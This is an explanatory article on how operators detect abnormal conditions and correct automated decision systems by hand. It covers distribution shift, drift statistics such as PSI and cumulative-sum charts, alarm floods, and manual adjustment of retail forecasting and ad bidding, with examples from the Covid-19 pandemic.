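# Human intervention in automated decision systems under abnormal conditions

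## What is human intervention, and why do unusual conditions call for it?

Human intervention in automated decision systems is the practice of letting people change a system's behaviour when it goes wrong. An automated decision system is software that repeatedly makes or recommends decisions from data, without a person working out each one. Such systems set fares, place advertisements, score loan applications, raise alarms in hospitals and steer vehicles. Most use machine learning, in which engineers fit a statistical model to records of past cases and the model then produces an answer for each new case. The person who supervises the system is its operator, and an intervention is anything the operator does to change its behaviour. Intervention matters most in abnormal conditions, which are periods when the data, the world or the organisation's aims differ so much from the usual that past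 performance is a poor guide.

A supermarket chain's stock system is an everyday example. Walmart's *Decking the aisles with data* describes software that uses past sales, online searches and page views to forecast demand and decide where to send each product across 4,700 stores, a calculation too large to do by hand. If a freak snowstorm in Florida led shoppers to buy up all the shovels, software that treated those sales as normal demand would send shovels there the next winter. Walmart therefore built in a way to remove such events from the record. Choosing which events to remove takes judgement. In Retail Brew's *Walmart taps inventory management system to predict demand ahead of holidays* (2023), a Walmart manager explained that a snowstorm should be removed if it happened in Arizona but kept if it happened in New York.

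Bad weather alone does not make conditions abnormal in the sense used here. Fortune (2026) reported that before a large winter storm in January 2026, Walmart used historical weather data to forecast the change in demand and moved ice melt and water into position early. By that summer, according to Retail Dive, its planners were simulating severe weather and using the results to reroute shipments. A storm may be a once-a-decade event for one shop, but a national chain has records of hundreds. Such records do not help with a one-off shock such as Covid-19, Retail Brew noted.

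### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop must act on a decision before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in. Writers often blur the two terms. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that "in the loop" can mean a worker who labels examples for a model in training, or a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation.

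Their remedy is a causal test of whether the process would still produce a decision without the person. If it would not, the person is a necessary part of the process, a "gate". If it would, but the person could have blocked or altered the decision, the person is a "switch". On an older scale of automation, a level 5 computer acts only once a human approves, and a level 6 computer acts unless a human vetoes in time. The scale treats this as a small step, but Baum and Laux consider it a difference in kind, because if the operator is absent, the level 5 computer does nothing while the level 6 computer carries out every decision. A crisis that overloads the operator therefore causes a backlog if the operator is a gate, and lets errors through if the operator is a switch.

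One person can hold both positions. A driver may have to confirm each lane change (a gate) while the car picks its own route unless the driver objects (a switch). Emergency braking is too fast for either, though the driver may be able to set its sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux therefore sort corrective involvement by timing. An operator can set bounds in advance, correct in real time, or review logs later and adjust the system for the future, but only real-time correction can fix the decision at hand.

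Someone acting as a gate must click "approve" on every case, but may do so without looking. Two habits lead to this: automation bias, which is following a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, and automation complacency, which is checking a system too little because it has usually been right. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate. They argue from definitions and offer no measurements of their own.

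### From approval to suspension

Interventions differ in how many decisions they affect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) examines a hospital tool that marks suspected bleeding on head scans, a case that illustrates this range.

Approval is the mildest form of intervention. The operator reads the output and either lets it through unchanged or refuses it. The next form is the override, in which the operator replaces a particular output with their own decision, as when a radiologist deletes a false finding from the tool's report on one patient. An override suits a single odd case but works poorly for a fault that recurs in every case, because the operator has to catch each instance separately.

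When a fault recurs, the operator needs to make a manual correction. This is a change to the data, assumptions or limits the system works with, so it alters many outputs together. The operator might correct the data by deleting sales from the Florida snowstorm, or correct an assumption by setting a demand forecast to assume that offices will stay shut until autumn. Tightening a limit goes further because it restricts what the system may do, whatever it calculates. Engineers call a fixed limit a guardrail, and a common example is a maximum price change. In the hospital example, a governance committee tightens a limit by restricting the scanning tool to certain groups of patients.

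Suspension is the strongest form of intervention. In a hospital, the clinical lead stops using the tool for the affected conditions, informs the digital team and reports the fault to the vendor. Suspension removes the tool's good outputs along with its bad ones, so something must replace them. If the designers have planned for this, the system switches to a fallback, a simpler behaviour for when it is stopped or unsure. A pricing system, for example, might charge a standard fare.

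### Four kinds of abnormality

Let x be everything the system has on record about a case, and y the outcome it is meant to predict. P(x) describes how often each kind of case appears, and P(y|x), the probability of y given x, describes how likely each outcome is for that kind of case. Their product, P(x, y) = P(x)P(y|x), describes the whole stream of data. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it now receives. It can come from a change in either P(x) or P(y|x).

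Sometimes only the mix of cases changes, so P(x) shifts while P(y|x) stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and used on older ones. Symptoms still point to the same diseases, but the model captures that relation only roughly for patients who were scarce in its training data. Consider a hypothetical stock system that misjudges 2% of ordinary orders and 40% of bulk orders. When bulk orders are 1% of the total, it misjudges 2.4% of all orders. If bulk orders rise to 30%, it misjudges 13.4%, even though its error rate for each type of order is unchanged.

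In other periods, the same inputs lead to different outcomes, which is a change in P(y|x). *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks* compares the two kinds of change for traffic lights.

In that 2025 paper, heavier traffic than the training data contained is a change in P(x). If the same number of waiting cars is now followed by different traffic at the junction over the next few minutes, P(y|x) has changed. The model is then wrong even about situations that were common in its training data, and more old data will not help. Google's flu model is a well-known example. In 2008 Google's researchers found that searches about flu tracked the illness, but by 2013 the model was overpredicting flu by a factor of two. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, attributes this to changes in how people searched, some of which Google's own product changes caused, though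 the full explanation remains unknown. A rise in the overall frequency of an outcome has a similar effect. If a disease becomes twice as common and its symptoms stay the same, then by Bayes's rule anyone with those symptoms is more likely to have it.

A broken data feed can look like either of these but needs the opposite treatment. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) defines data corruption as an upstream fault that alters the recorded inputs but not the relation the model should capture. Fitting the model to such data is a mistake because it builds the fault into the model. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitors there give different readings for the same patient. The remedy is to calibrate the readings, since reweighting the data does little. Outcomes can also be recorded wrongly. Covid-19 had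 no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals entered early cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. A feed can also carry false information. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to announce explosions at the White House, and the Dow Jones index lost $136 billion in value for about three minutes. According to CSET, one likely cause was software that rated the tweet as reliable.

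Finally, an organisation's aims may change while its data and model remain sound. Uber's surge pricing raises fares when demand exceeds the supply of drivers. During the hostage siege at a Sydney café in December 2014, fares reportedly rose fourfold as people hurried out of the business district. The company told CNN Money (2014) that higher prices serve to bring out more drivers. By that standard the system worked, but people no longer wanted it to, and the software could not have detected that change from any amount of new data. A firm that dropped the phrase "going viral" from its advertising copy in 2020 faced the same kind of problem.

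Uber has also corrected the same fault both in real time and in advance. During the London Bridge attack of June 2017, it suspended surge pricing nearly an hour after the violence began and later promised refunds, Fortune (2017) reported. In New York, a 2014 agreement with the state's attorney general already capped fares during any "abnormal disruption of the market", including severe weather, war and whatever leads the governor to declare an emergency (Fortune, 2014). After a shooting in the New York subway in 2022, Uber switched off surge pricing and capped fares across the city, under a standing policy of capping at once, but it still had to offer refunds for unintended charges, according to Fortune (2022). Such a rule settles what to do in an emergency, but someone still has to recognise that one has started.

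Real cases rarely fit a single category. Butler and colleagues argue that in healthcare several components usually shift together, so correcting for one shift may leave the others uncorrected.

### Why retraining comes late

An outdated model can be refitted on recent records, but only once those records include the outcomes, which take time to arrive. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives the examples of a bank confirming a fraud after a dispute, a laboratory confirming a diagnosis after its tests, and a borrower defaulting months after the loan. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the interval before the outcome is known the "blind period".

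The delays add up. A lender might need 90 days to see whether a loan is going bad, and want 30 days' worth of new loans to learn from. If its customers' behaviour changes on 1 March, it cannot start retraining its model until late June, when it learns the outcome of the last of those loans. Regulated firms must also check a new model before they release it, and Solozobov notes that the gap between suspecting a problem and confirming it can reach six months or more.

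Until outcomes are known, an operator can see only the inputs. The operator can therefore detect a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), within hours, but a change only in how outcomes depend on inputs, P(y|x), stays hidden. Fraudsters exploit this by making stolen-card purchases look ordinary. In Solozobov's simulations on about 590,000 card transactions, monitoring without outcomes caught changes that altered the inputs but missed those that didn't.

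Hollister (2020), in *Here's how to check in on your AI system*, argued in May 2020, early in the pandemic, that even systems that update themselves continuously cannot keep up with a large change, because they need large amounts of new data to learn new rules. The data may also lack a factor that has become important, in which case engineers have to redesign the system. Even a successful retraining can be wasted if conditions shift again, and she doubted that the shopping habits of that spring were stable enough to be worth modelling. For the short term, she recommended more human oversight, arguing that people usually handle novelty better than AI does. This was reasonable at the time, but she gave no measurements to support it.

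Sadeghian and colleagues turn similar advice into a rule. When their software detects a change, it retrains the model only if enough outcomes have arrived and the model has measurably worsened. Otherwise, it alerts a person and keeps the current model running. If a retrained model does badly in a trial, the software restores the old one. They predicted that this policy would never do meaningfully worse than simpler ones, but the prediction failed in tests on 13 data streams. When retraining costs were low, policies that retrained often did better. When the costs were high, the new policy beat periodic retraining, retraining at every alarm and doing nothing on four of the streams, within limited cost ranges. It lost to retraining policies even on the stream built to test corrupted data. The case for calling a person is therefore weaker when retraining costs are low and outcomes arrive quickly.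 However, the experiments provide little evidence about the value of the person, because an alert incurs a cost and starts closer monitoring, but no operator replies with a correction.

### Spring 2020

The Covid-19 pandemic gave many firms their first experience of all this at once. Their software predates today's large general-purpose models, but *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) finds that these models also occasionally make unacceptable errors under distribution shift. Much of what outsiders know about that spring comes from Heaven's (2020) MIT Technology Review article, *Our Weird Behavior During the Pandemic is Messing with AI Models*. It reports that pandemic goods took over the ten most common Amazon searches in several countries in less than a week at the end of February.

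One company in Heaven's article supplied sauces and condiments to shops in India. When bulk orders broke its automated stock system's forecasts, it called in a consultancy, Pactera Edge, whose vice-president Rajeev Sharma explained that the system "was never trained on a spike like this". This is a simple case of a change in P(x). Sharma also described an investment firm whose software scored the mood of news articles and issued daily recommendations. With nearly all news gloomier than usual, he expected its advice to be badly skewed. In April 2020 the gloom in an article mostly reflected the pandemic rather than news about a particular company, as it perhaps had before. Both accounts come from Sharma, whose firm repairs such systems, and neither includes figures for the losses or for how well the repair worked.

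The clothing retailer Stitch Fix already used algorithms to recommend garments and thousands of human stylists to decide what to send each customer. Stitch Fix (2020) reports that its sales of leggings, yoga pants and similar items rose 350% from the year before. The company's director of data science says in *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior* (Pressman, 2020) that stylists had to anticipate customers' tastes because the algorithms no longer matched them.

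A colleague, vice-president of data science Stephanie Yee, gave a more complicated account in *How Stitch Fix Relies on Data Science*, an interview from late 2020. She said that algorithms adapt much faster than people, since retraining thousands of stylists takes time and some of the firm's models refresh every week. But the forecast of how much clothing to buy for the following year did need people. The team kept the forecasting model and changed its assumptions by hand, with help from a data scientist who had once been an epidemiologist and could make sense of the news. The data scientist's expertise was private information, which is relevant knowledge that the operator has and the system's data do not contain. Stitch Fix relied on stylists for individual choices and on a manual correction for the purchasing plan, and neither executive compared how much each helped.

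The pandemic did little harm to many models. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) reports an August 2020 survey in which around 35% of banks said the pandemic had hurt their models' performance. The sample was broad, since the 26 banks held about 88% of UK bank assets, but the answers do not show how serious the harm was. August was also early to judge models whose outcomes take months to arrive.

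Featurespace, a company that detects card fraud, told Heaven that its engineers had needed to step in only to adjust for a surge in sales of garden equipment and power tools. Fraud detection had looked especially vulnerable, because it flags unusual purchases and almost everyone's purchases had become unusual. But Featurespace's founder, David Excell, called people's new spending "a contraction of their old habits". Purchases tend to raise suspicion when they are expensive or made somewhere new, and people were putting off expensive purchases and staying with familiar shops. A rival, Feedzai, gave a similar report in FF News' *Cracking or coping*, saying that its models already handled spikes such as Black Friday and that fraudulent payments still stood out against each customer's normal behaviour.

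Both firms sell fraud detection, and Chartis Research's *Fraud-busting in the new ‘normal’* found that false alarms overwhelmed financial firms' systems during the same pandemic. Both accounts could be true if the systems relied on different signs of fraud. A lockdown that keeps people away from unfamiliar shops will cause few false alarms in a model that looks for purchases at such shops, but many in a model that compares today's purchases with last year's.

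## How can operators tell that conditions have become abnormal?

Operators can look for signs of abnormal conditions in the format of the incoming data, its content, the system's outputs, and the errors later found in those outputs. These signs appear in that order. A malformed record shows up within a second but may do no harm, while errors measure the harm directly but can take months to appear.

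### Failed checks and changed inputs

A data check compares each record with simple rules as it arrives. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* lists faults to look for, such as unexpected variables, incompatible data types and inconsistent measurements. Such checks catch an empty price field, but they miss false or unusual data in the right format. The false tweet from the hacked Associated Press account would have passed, as would the panic purchases of March 2020. Tight limits can also reject accurate data. For example, a check that discards any order ten times the usual size will discard the first real evidence of panic buying.

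The next step is to compare the content of recent data with that of an earlier period. Banks commonly do this with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts the cases into categories, works out each category's share in the old and new data, and adds up one term per category:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Each category whose share has changed adds a positive amount to the index, because the two factors always have the same sign, and a category whose share is unchanged adds nothing. Suppose staples rise from 10% to 40% of the searches on a shopping site, and everything else falls from 90% to 60%. Staples contribute 0.30 × ln(4), or about 0.42, and everything else contributes −0.30 × ln(0.667), or about 0.12, so the index is about 0.54.

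The customary alarm level for the population stability index is 0.25. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces it to a 1994 book by Edward Lewis, who suggested taking no action below 0.10, investigating between 0.10 and 0.25, and considering a new model above 0.25. The paper calls these levels arbitrary because they ignore the number of cases. One borrower changing category can push the index above the alarm level in a portfolio of fewer than 100, while large numbers of borrowers can change category in a portfolio of more than a million without triggering the alarm.

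Small samples are a problem because random variation alone raises the index. With ten categories and a large reference set, it produces an average index of roughly 9 divided by the number of new cases, which is 0.18 for 50 cases and 0.045 for 200. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) calculated the index for 30 simulated days on census income data that had not changed, with the alarm set at 0.2. The alarm went off on all 30 days with batches of 50 cases, on 29 with batches of 100, on about 12 with 150 and on fewer than two with 200. A small lender may need a month to collect the 200 cases that a busy website collects in seconds.

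Singh also shifted the ages in the data gradually over ten days. When the shift was 20 years, the index took an average of 2.6 days to raise its first alarm on batches of 200. When it was five years, the index took 5.2 days and raised alarms on only 40% of the days in the period. An older method, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It gave far fewer false alarms than the index on small batches and detected the 20-year shift slightly sooner. These results come from one dataset and an artificial change in one variable.

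The index also depends on how the analyst draws the categories. If staples share a category with all other food, a switch from restaurant-style ingredients to flour and rice does not change the index. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) points out that the index is infinite if a category appears in one period but not the other. This would happen with a search term such as "Covid test", which had no share in 2019. Analysts can avoid this by putting new and rare items into an "other" category, but doing so hides what is new about them.

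### Changed outputs

An operator can watch the distribution of a system's scores or decisions as the system produces them, without waiting for outcomes. This has an advantage over watching dozens of inputs separately, because the model's score already gives most weight to the inputs that matter to its decisions.

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor for data shifts on records of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks, and the monitor compared its predictions for different groups of patients. When they treated the pandemic as a single period, they found no shift. A rolling 14-day window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. A long window can hide a short crisis by averaging it with calmer periods,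 but a short window contains fewer cases, so its results are more affected by chance.

Outputs can also look normal while the system fails. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tracked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024, through long dialogues. Its accuracy fell from 0.61 in the first five turns to 0.08 in the last twenty, while a measure of stability, or how alike its replies were, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A monitor set to detect falling stability would have missed the failure.

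A model's confidence has a similar weakness. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on cars and trucks that is then shown a picture of a dog. Its training didn't require it to learn what separates dogs from vehicles. Its uncertainty measures how hard it is to choose between "car" and "truck", so it may be confident in one of them even though both are wrong.

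### Errors and the cumulative-sum chart

Prediction errors are the most direct evidence, and they also expose faults in the data feed that earlier checks missed, as *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) notes. But detecting changes from errors can be slow. In tests on supply-chain forecasts, *DriftGuard* (2026) found that an error-based detector caught 92% of the changes but needed 12 days to tell them from normal variation. Statistical tests on the data took six days but gave more false alarms. Errors show up quickly in sales forecasts because the outcome is known the next day, whereas lenders wait months for outcomes and advertisers have to wait for clicks to turn into sales.

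Some errors never appear in the records. A lender does not find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A shop that sells out of flour records only what it sold, not how much customers wanted, so when demand exceeds the forecast, the forecast looks more accurate than it was.

A single large error may be bad luck, whereas a run of moderate errors in one direction suggests that something has changed. The cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page devised for factories, detects such runs. The operator first uses a stable period to find the average error, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely errors normally scatter. The operator then chooses an allowance, K, usually half the size of the change worth detecting, and an alarm threshold, H, often four or five standard deviations. For each new error, x, the chart updates a running total, S:

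new S = max(0, old S + x − μ − K)

Errors smaller than the allowance reduce the total, though never below zero. Larger errors increase it, and the alarm sounds when it passes H. A second total does the same for errors in the opposite direction, so the chart also detects forecasts that have become too high.

For example, a shop's daily forecast error, actual sales minus forecast, averages zero with a standard deviation of 100 units. The shop wants to detect a change of 100 units, so it sets K at 50. It sets H at 400. Demand rises on day 3.

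| Day | Forecast error | Error minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +80 | +30 | 30 |
| 2 | −60 | −110 | 0 |
| 3 | +120 | +70 | 70 |
| 4 | +180 | +130 | 200 |
| 5 | +90 | +40 | 240 |
| 6 | +200 | +150 | 390 |
| 7 | +160 | +110 | 500 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the fifth day of higher demand, although no single error was larger than two standard deviations.

Raising H makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*, using simulations where a performance score fell from 0.86 to 0.83 and normally varied by 0.05 from day to day. With H at four standard deviations, the chart took about 27 days to detect the drop and gave a false alarm roughly every 404 days. With H at five, it took 37 days and gave a false alarm every 1,251 days. Larger changes are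 much easier to detect. *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) reports that a change of 1.5 standard deviations in a breast-cancer model took five days on average to detect, with 293 days between false alarms. The paper adds that the chart can also run on measures that don't require outcomes.

The researchers introduced all of these changes suddenly, after a stable period. A real operator also needs a stable period to establish what is normal. A shop that first set up its chart in April 2020 would have set its baseline from lockdown shopping.

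### Does a detected shift mean a less accurate model?

An alarm that the data have shifted often does not mean that accuracy has fallen. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested 15 existing detectors on 14 shifts, using models that make predictions from tables of data. Seven of the shifts were harmful, meaning that accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, and seven were not. In a dataset on US incomes, accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift, yet 12 of the 15 detectors raised the alarm practically every time. One standard test of whether two samples differ flagged at least 90% of the batches in six of the seven harmful shifts. It also fired practically every time on five of the seven harmless ones, so its alarms carried little information about accuracy.

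Nguyen and colleagues built a detector meant to flag harmful shifts in the data. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to stay correct on a set of known cases while contradicting its own earlier predictions on the new batch. The model can do both if the new cases differ from the known ones, but if they are similar, the two goals conflict and errors on the known cases stay high. The better version of the detector flagged at least 99% of the batches in six harmful shifts and 71% in the seventh, but it also flagged every batch in two harmless shifts. The team tuned the detector for these results using examples of shifted data, which an operator facing a new crisis would not have, though a fixed setting did about as well on average.

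The remaining false alarms occur because a monitor without outcome data cannot identify the regions where the model makes mistakes. Accuracy depends on how many cases move into those regions, but the monitor reacts to movement anywhere. The detector also does not cover engineering faults or changes in how outcomes depend on inputs.

*CURE-OOD* (2026) found an equally weak link between how easily a shift in the data can be detected and how much it reduces accuracy, in models that predict the course of head and neck cancer from CT scans. The test scans came from machines with different settings. With a longer exposure time, the best detector's score for recognising unfamiliar scans was about 0.65 for two of the models, where 0.5 is chance, but one model's accuracy in ranking patients by risk fell by 5 points and the other's by 30. Across all 16 combinations of setting and prediction, the correlation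 between detectability and lost accuracy was 0.26 on one measure and 0.05 on another. Each test set held only 100 patients, so the individual figures are rough.

Other methods try to estimate a model's accuracy without outcomes, rather than detect shifts. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well ten of them could rank models from best to worst, using 29 datasets and 1,444 models. Nine did well on one set of small pictures that researchers had artificially blurred or otherwise degraded, but none did well on wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. Six tended to rank the models backwards on chest X-rays of women who were ill, a group on which the models did poorly. Ranking models is different from noticing that one model has got worse, but these findings are a reason for caution about methods whose good results come from artificially degraded data.

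Those tests used shifts that researchers had built or selected in ordinary times. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues, 2024) used data from a real crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic. The team replayed 90,581 chest X-ray studies, taken at Massachusetts General Hospital between July 2019 and June 2021, through a model that looks for nine findings. Their monitor combined patient and scan information, the appearance of the images and the model's outputs into one score. All three components rose in March 2020, and the combined score stayed high until the end of the study period.

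The effect on accuracy varied by finding. Accuracy on enlarged hearts fell sharply when the score was above its alarm level, staying within its usual range in 5% of the 30-day windows, compared with 71% when the score was below that level. Accuracy on cloudy areas of the lung improved beyond its usual range, and accuracy on fluid in the lungs hardly changed. Merkow and colleagues conclude that a high score is a "sensitive but not specific" sign of a change in performance. Suspending the whole model at the alarm would have meant losing its readings for findings on which accuracy had held steady or improved, so the sensible response was to check a sample of recent cases for each finding.

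### False alarms and alarm floods

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if abnormal days are rare. Suppose 2% of days are abnormal, and a detector catches 90% of them but also raises an alarm on 5% of normal days. Out of 1,000 days, 20 are abnormal, and the detector catches 18. It also raises 49 false alarms on the 980 normal days, so 18 of the 67 alarms, about 27%, are real.

False alarms add up in large firms, which may run many charts at once. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a cumulative-sum chart with common settings gives a false alarm about once in 465 observations. A retailer that checks a chart for each of 1,000 products daily would get about two false alarms a day. Singh warns that engineers who receive too many alarms begin to ignore them or switch them off.

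Waiting until several detectors agree, as *DriftGuard* does, can reduce false alarms. If this lowered false alarms from 5% of normal days to 1%, and the share of abnormal days detected from 90% to 80%, about 62% of alarms in the example would be real. The gain is smaller when the detectors use the same data, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

Alarms can be useless in a crisis, even if they are all real, because there may be too many to read. Oil refineries and chemical plants have studied this problem for decades. A widely used guide from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, recommends fewer than one alarm per ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset, according to a summary by the engineering company ABB. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics* gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm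 flood, which ends when the rate drops below five per ten minutes. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, operators can manage ten alarms in ten minutes only for short periods and only if the alarms are simple.

Actual rates are far higher. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives averages of five to nine alarms per ten minutes in different industries, with peaks of 180 to 350. It also reports that 35% of alarms carried high priority, against a recommended 5%, so the priority labels give operators little help in choosing what to read first. The guideline for steady operation is achievable, since about a third of the 37 operator consoles in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) met it. But that figure describes normal running, and a plant with few alarms on an ordinary day can still flood its operators with them in an emergency.

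Wilkins's *In a Crisis, Are Machines Better than Humans?* quotes the incident report on a 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales. According to the report, two operators faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Wilkins also describes Qantas Flight 32, which had an engine blow apart over Indonesia in 2010. The pilots received 54 messages on a screen with room for ten. Five experienced pilots happened to be aboard, and they still needed 50 minutes to work through the messages.

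A lockdown could likewise flood a firm's dashboards with alarms, since it moves many inputs, outputs and error charts together. The plant guidelines do not transfer directly, because a person correcting demand forecasts usually has hours to respond, while a refinery operator has minutes. Grouping alarms by likely cause would still help, because a single change in shoppers' behaviour would then produce one message instead of a thousand.

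### What monitors cannot see

A monitor can detect only what appears in its data, so it cannot warn operators in advance that the government will close shops or that the marketing department has planned a half-price sale. Massachusetts declared a state of emergency on 10 March 2020, and Merkow and colleagues found that 27 of their monitor's daily readings after that date were still below the alarm level. Each reading covered 30 days of X-rays, so weeks of ordinary cases diluted the new ones. Anyone at the hospital who followed the news knew of the emergency almost four weeks before the monitor reached its alarm level.

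Planned events are easier to pass on to a model than unplanned ones. If the marketing department enters its promotions in a calendar that the forecasting software reads, the model can allow for them as it does for Christmas, provided that its data include similar promotions. Unplanned events need a person who can turn news into numbers, as the former epidemiologist at Stitch Fix did for the clothing forecast. A firm can also tie its response to an official announcement, as Uber did with its fare cap in New York. A hospital could have started checking the X-ray model by hand when the declaration of 10 March was made.

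Operators can also learn of abnormal conditions from the system's users. Merkow and colleagues observe that many healthcare organisations rely on users to report problems. A radiologist may notice a run of bad readings before it shows up on any chart, but such reports often don't explain the cause.

Outside knowledge also changes how operators should interpret an alarm. In the earlier example, only 27% of alarms were real because only 2% of days were abnormal. If the operator has heard that a lockdown is likely and puts the chance of an abnormal day at 50%, an alarm from the same detector has about a 95% chance of being real. A jump in orders on the first morning of a planned sale is what the firm hoped for, so an operator who knows about the sale can leave the system alone.

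## How do advertising firms correct automated bidding by hand?

Software buys most online advertising at auctions held whenever a page with ad space loads, and it bids too quickly for a person to approve each offer. Advertisers used to enter a bid for each group of search keywords. With automated bidding, they submit a goal and some limits, and the software sets the individual bids, as the survey *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024) explains. This method accounted for more than 80% of online advertising traffic in 2020, according to *Efficiency of the Generalized Second-Price Auction for Value Maximizers* (2023). Its operators are therefore on the loop. Overriding a single bid worth less than a dollar would achieve little, so they correct by hand the numbers the software uses to calculate all its bids.

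### From a sales target to a bid

A common goal is a target cost per sale. The advertiser names the average amount it is willing to spend on advertising for each sale, and the system bids according to how likely the ad is to produce one, as Google's *About Target CPA bidding* describes. The trade calls the desired action a "conversion", since it may also be a sign-up or a download, and the share of clicks that lead to one is the conversion rate. In the simplest case:

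bid per click = target cost per sale × predicted conversion rate

If the target is $20 per sale and the model predicts that 4% of clicks will lead to a sale, the bid is $0.80 per click. A sale then takes 25 clicks on average, which cost $20 in total. For a shopper with a predicted rate of 1%, the bid is $0.20. Google aims to keep only the average cost per sale at $20, so some sales will cost more and some less.

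*Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) gives a more general rule, in which the bid for showing an ad once is μ × t × p. The target cost per sale is t, the predicted chance that showing the ad leads to a sale is p, and μ is a multiplier that the software tunes. If 5% of viewers click and 4% of those buy, p is 0.2%, so with a $20 target and μ at 1, the bid is $0.04 per showing. When the winner pays its own bid and the predictions are right, each sale costs μ × t on average, so a multiplier of 1 meets the target.

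The examples below assume that the winner of an auction pays its full bid, which keeps the arithmetic simple but overstates the cost of some mistakes in search advertising. Google's search auction ranks ads by a score that combines the bid with the quality of the ad, and the winner usually pays only what it needs to beat the next competitor, according to Google. Auctions for display ads, the banners on other websites, have moved towards charging the full bid.

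In either kind of auction, the predicted conversion rate depends more on the past than any other part of the calculation. If the true rate falls from 4% to 2% and the prediction stays at 4%, the software keeps bidding $0.80 for clicks that are worth $0.40, and each sale costs $40.

### What firms changed in spring 2020

Nozzle is a London consultancy that runs algorithmic advertising for Amazon sellers. Early in the pandemic, its chief executive, Rael Cline, told Heaven that the delivery time a seller quoted had become one of the best predictors of whether a click would lead to a sale. Shoppers had previously been able to take fast delivery for granted, so a model trained on earlier sales may have given it little weight. Nozzle was talking to its clients about adjusting their algorithms to account for delivery time. A seller who could not deliver faster than a competitor might do better not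 to try to outbid it.

Cline also suggested watching rivals' stock. If a competitor had run out of a product, the seller could bid low and gamble that the competitor would stay out of the auction. This correction differs because the click is still worth as much as before, and only the price needed to win it has changed. Bidding low saves money if the winner pays its own bid, but if the winner pays just enough to beat the next bidder, the price falls without any correction when a strong rival leaves.

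Amazon seemed to be making changes of its own. It normally promotes sellers who store their goods in its warehouses and let it handle delivery, so someone searching for a Nintendo Switch would probably see one of those sellers beside the "Add to Basket" button. In spring 2020, Cline said, its algorithms appeared more likely to promote sellers who shipped their own goods, which would have relieved the warehouses. He was inferring this from outside the company. If he was right, Amazon had changed the aim of its ranking, which would have disrupted many sellers' bidding software. A seller who lost the prominent position would have made fewer sales per click and could not have found the reason in its own data.

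Phrasee, another London company, used software to write marketing emails and Facebook ads. The software generated many phrases and a neural network picked the ones it rated best, while people checked the inputs and outputs. When the pandemic began, the company tightened its limits on language. It banned the phrases "going viral", "OMG", "stock up" and "brace yourself". It also banned references to discouraged activities, such as "party wear", and emojis that readers might find too cheerful or too alarming. Its chief executive, Parry Malm, said that people did not want marketing to make them anxious.

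These bans were a safeguard, because a model that picks phrases by their past success would not account for offence they might start to cause. The bans may also have reduced clicks for Phrasee's clients, since urgent language is a standard way to sell. The company published no comparison of sales before and after the bans, so Malm's account does not establish whether they helped its clients commercially.

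Cline argued that a firm needs a data science team "who can connect what's going on in the world" to its algorithms, because "an algorithm would never pick some of this stuff up". That spring, demand shifted from toilet paper one week to puzzles and gym equipment the next, too fast for anyone to set up a system and leave it alone.

Cline's argument is strongest for information that is not yet in the data. Someone must first notice that delivery times affect sales, but once engineers record them, a model can learn the effect, probably more precisely than a person could estimate it. Cline was also describing a service that his own company sold, and he gave no figures for how much its clients gained. A small seller might spend more on such a team than it could save by correcting misplaced bids.

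### Seasonality adjustments

Google offers advertisers two standard tools for correcting its automated bidding, which it calls Smart Bidding. The older one, the seasonality adjustment, lets an advertiser announce a short expected change in the conversion rate. *Introducing seasonality adjustments for Smart Bidding* (Shah, 2019) gave the example of a weekend flash sale by a shop whose similar sales had raised conversion by 50% in the past. The shop enters the percentage, the start and end dates and the affected campaigns, and the system takes the expected rise into account when it bids during the sale.

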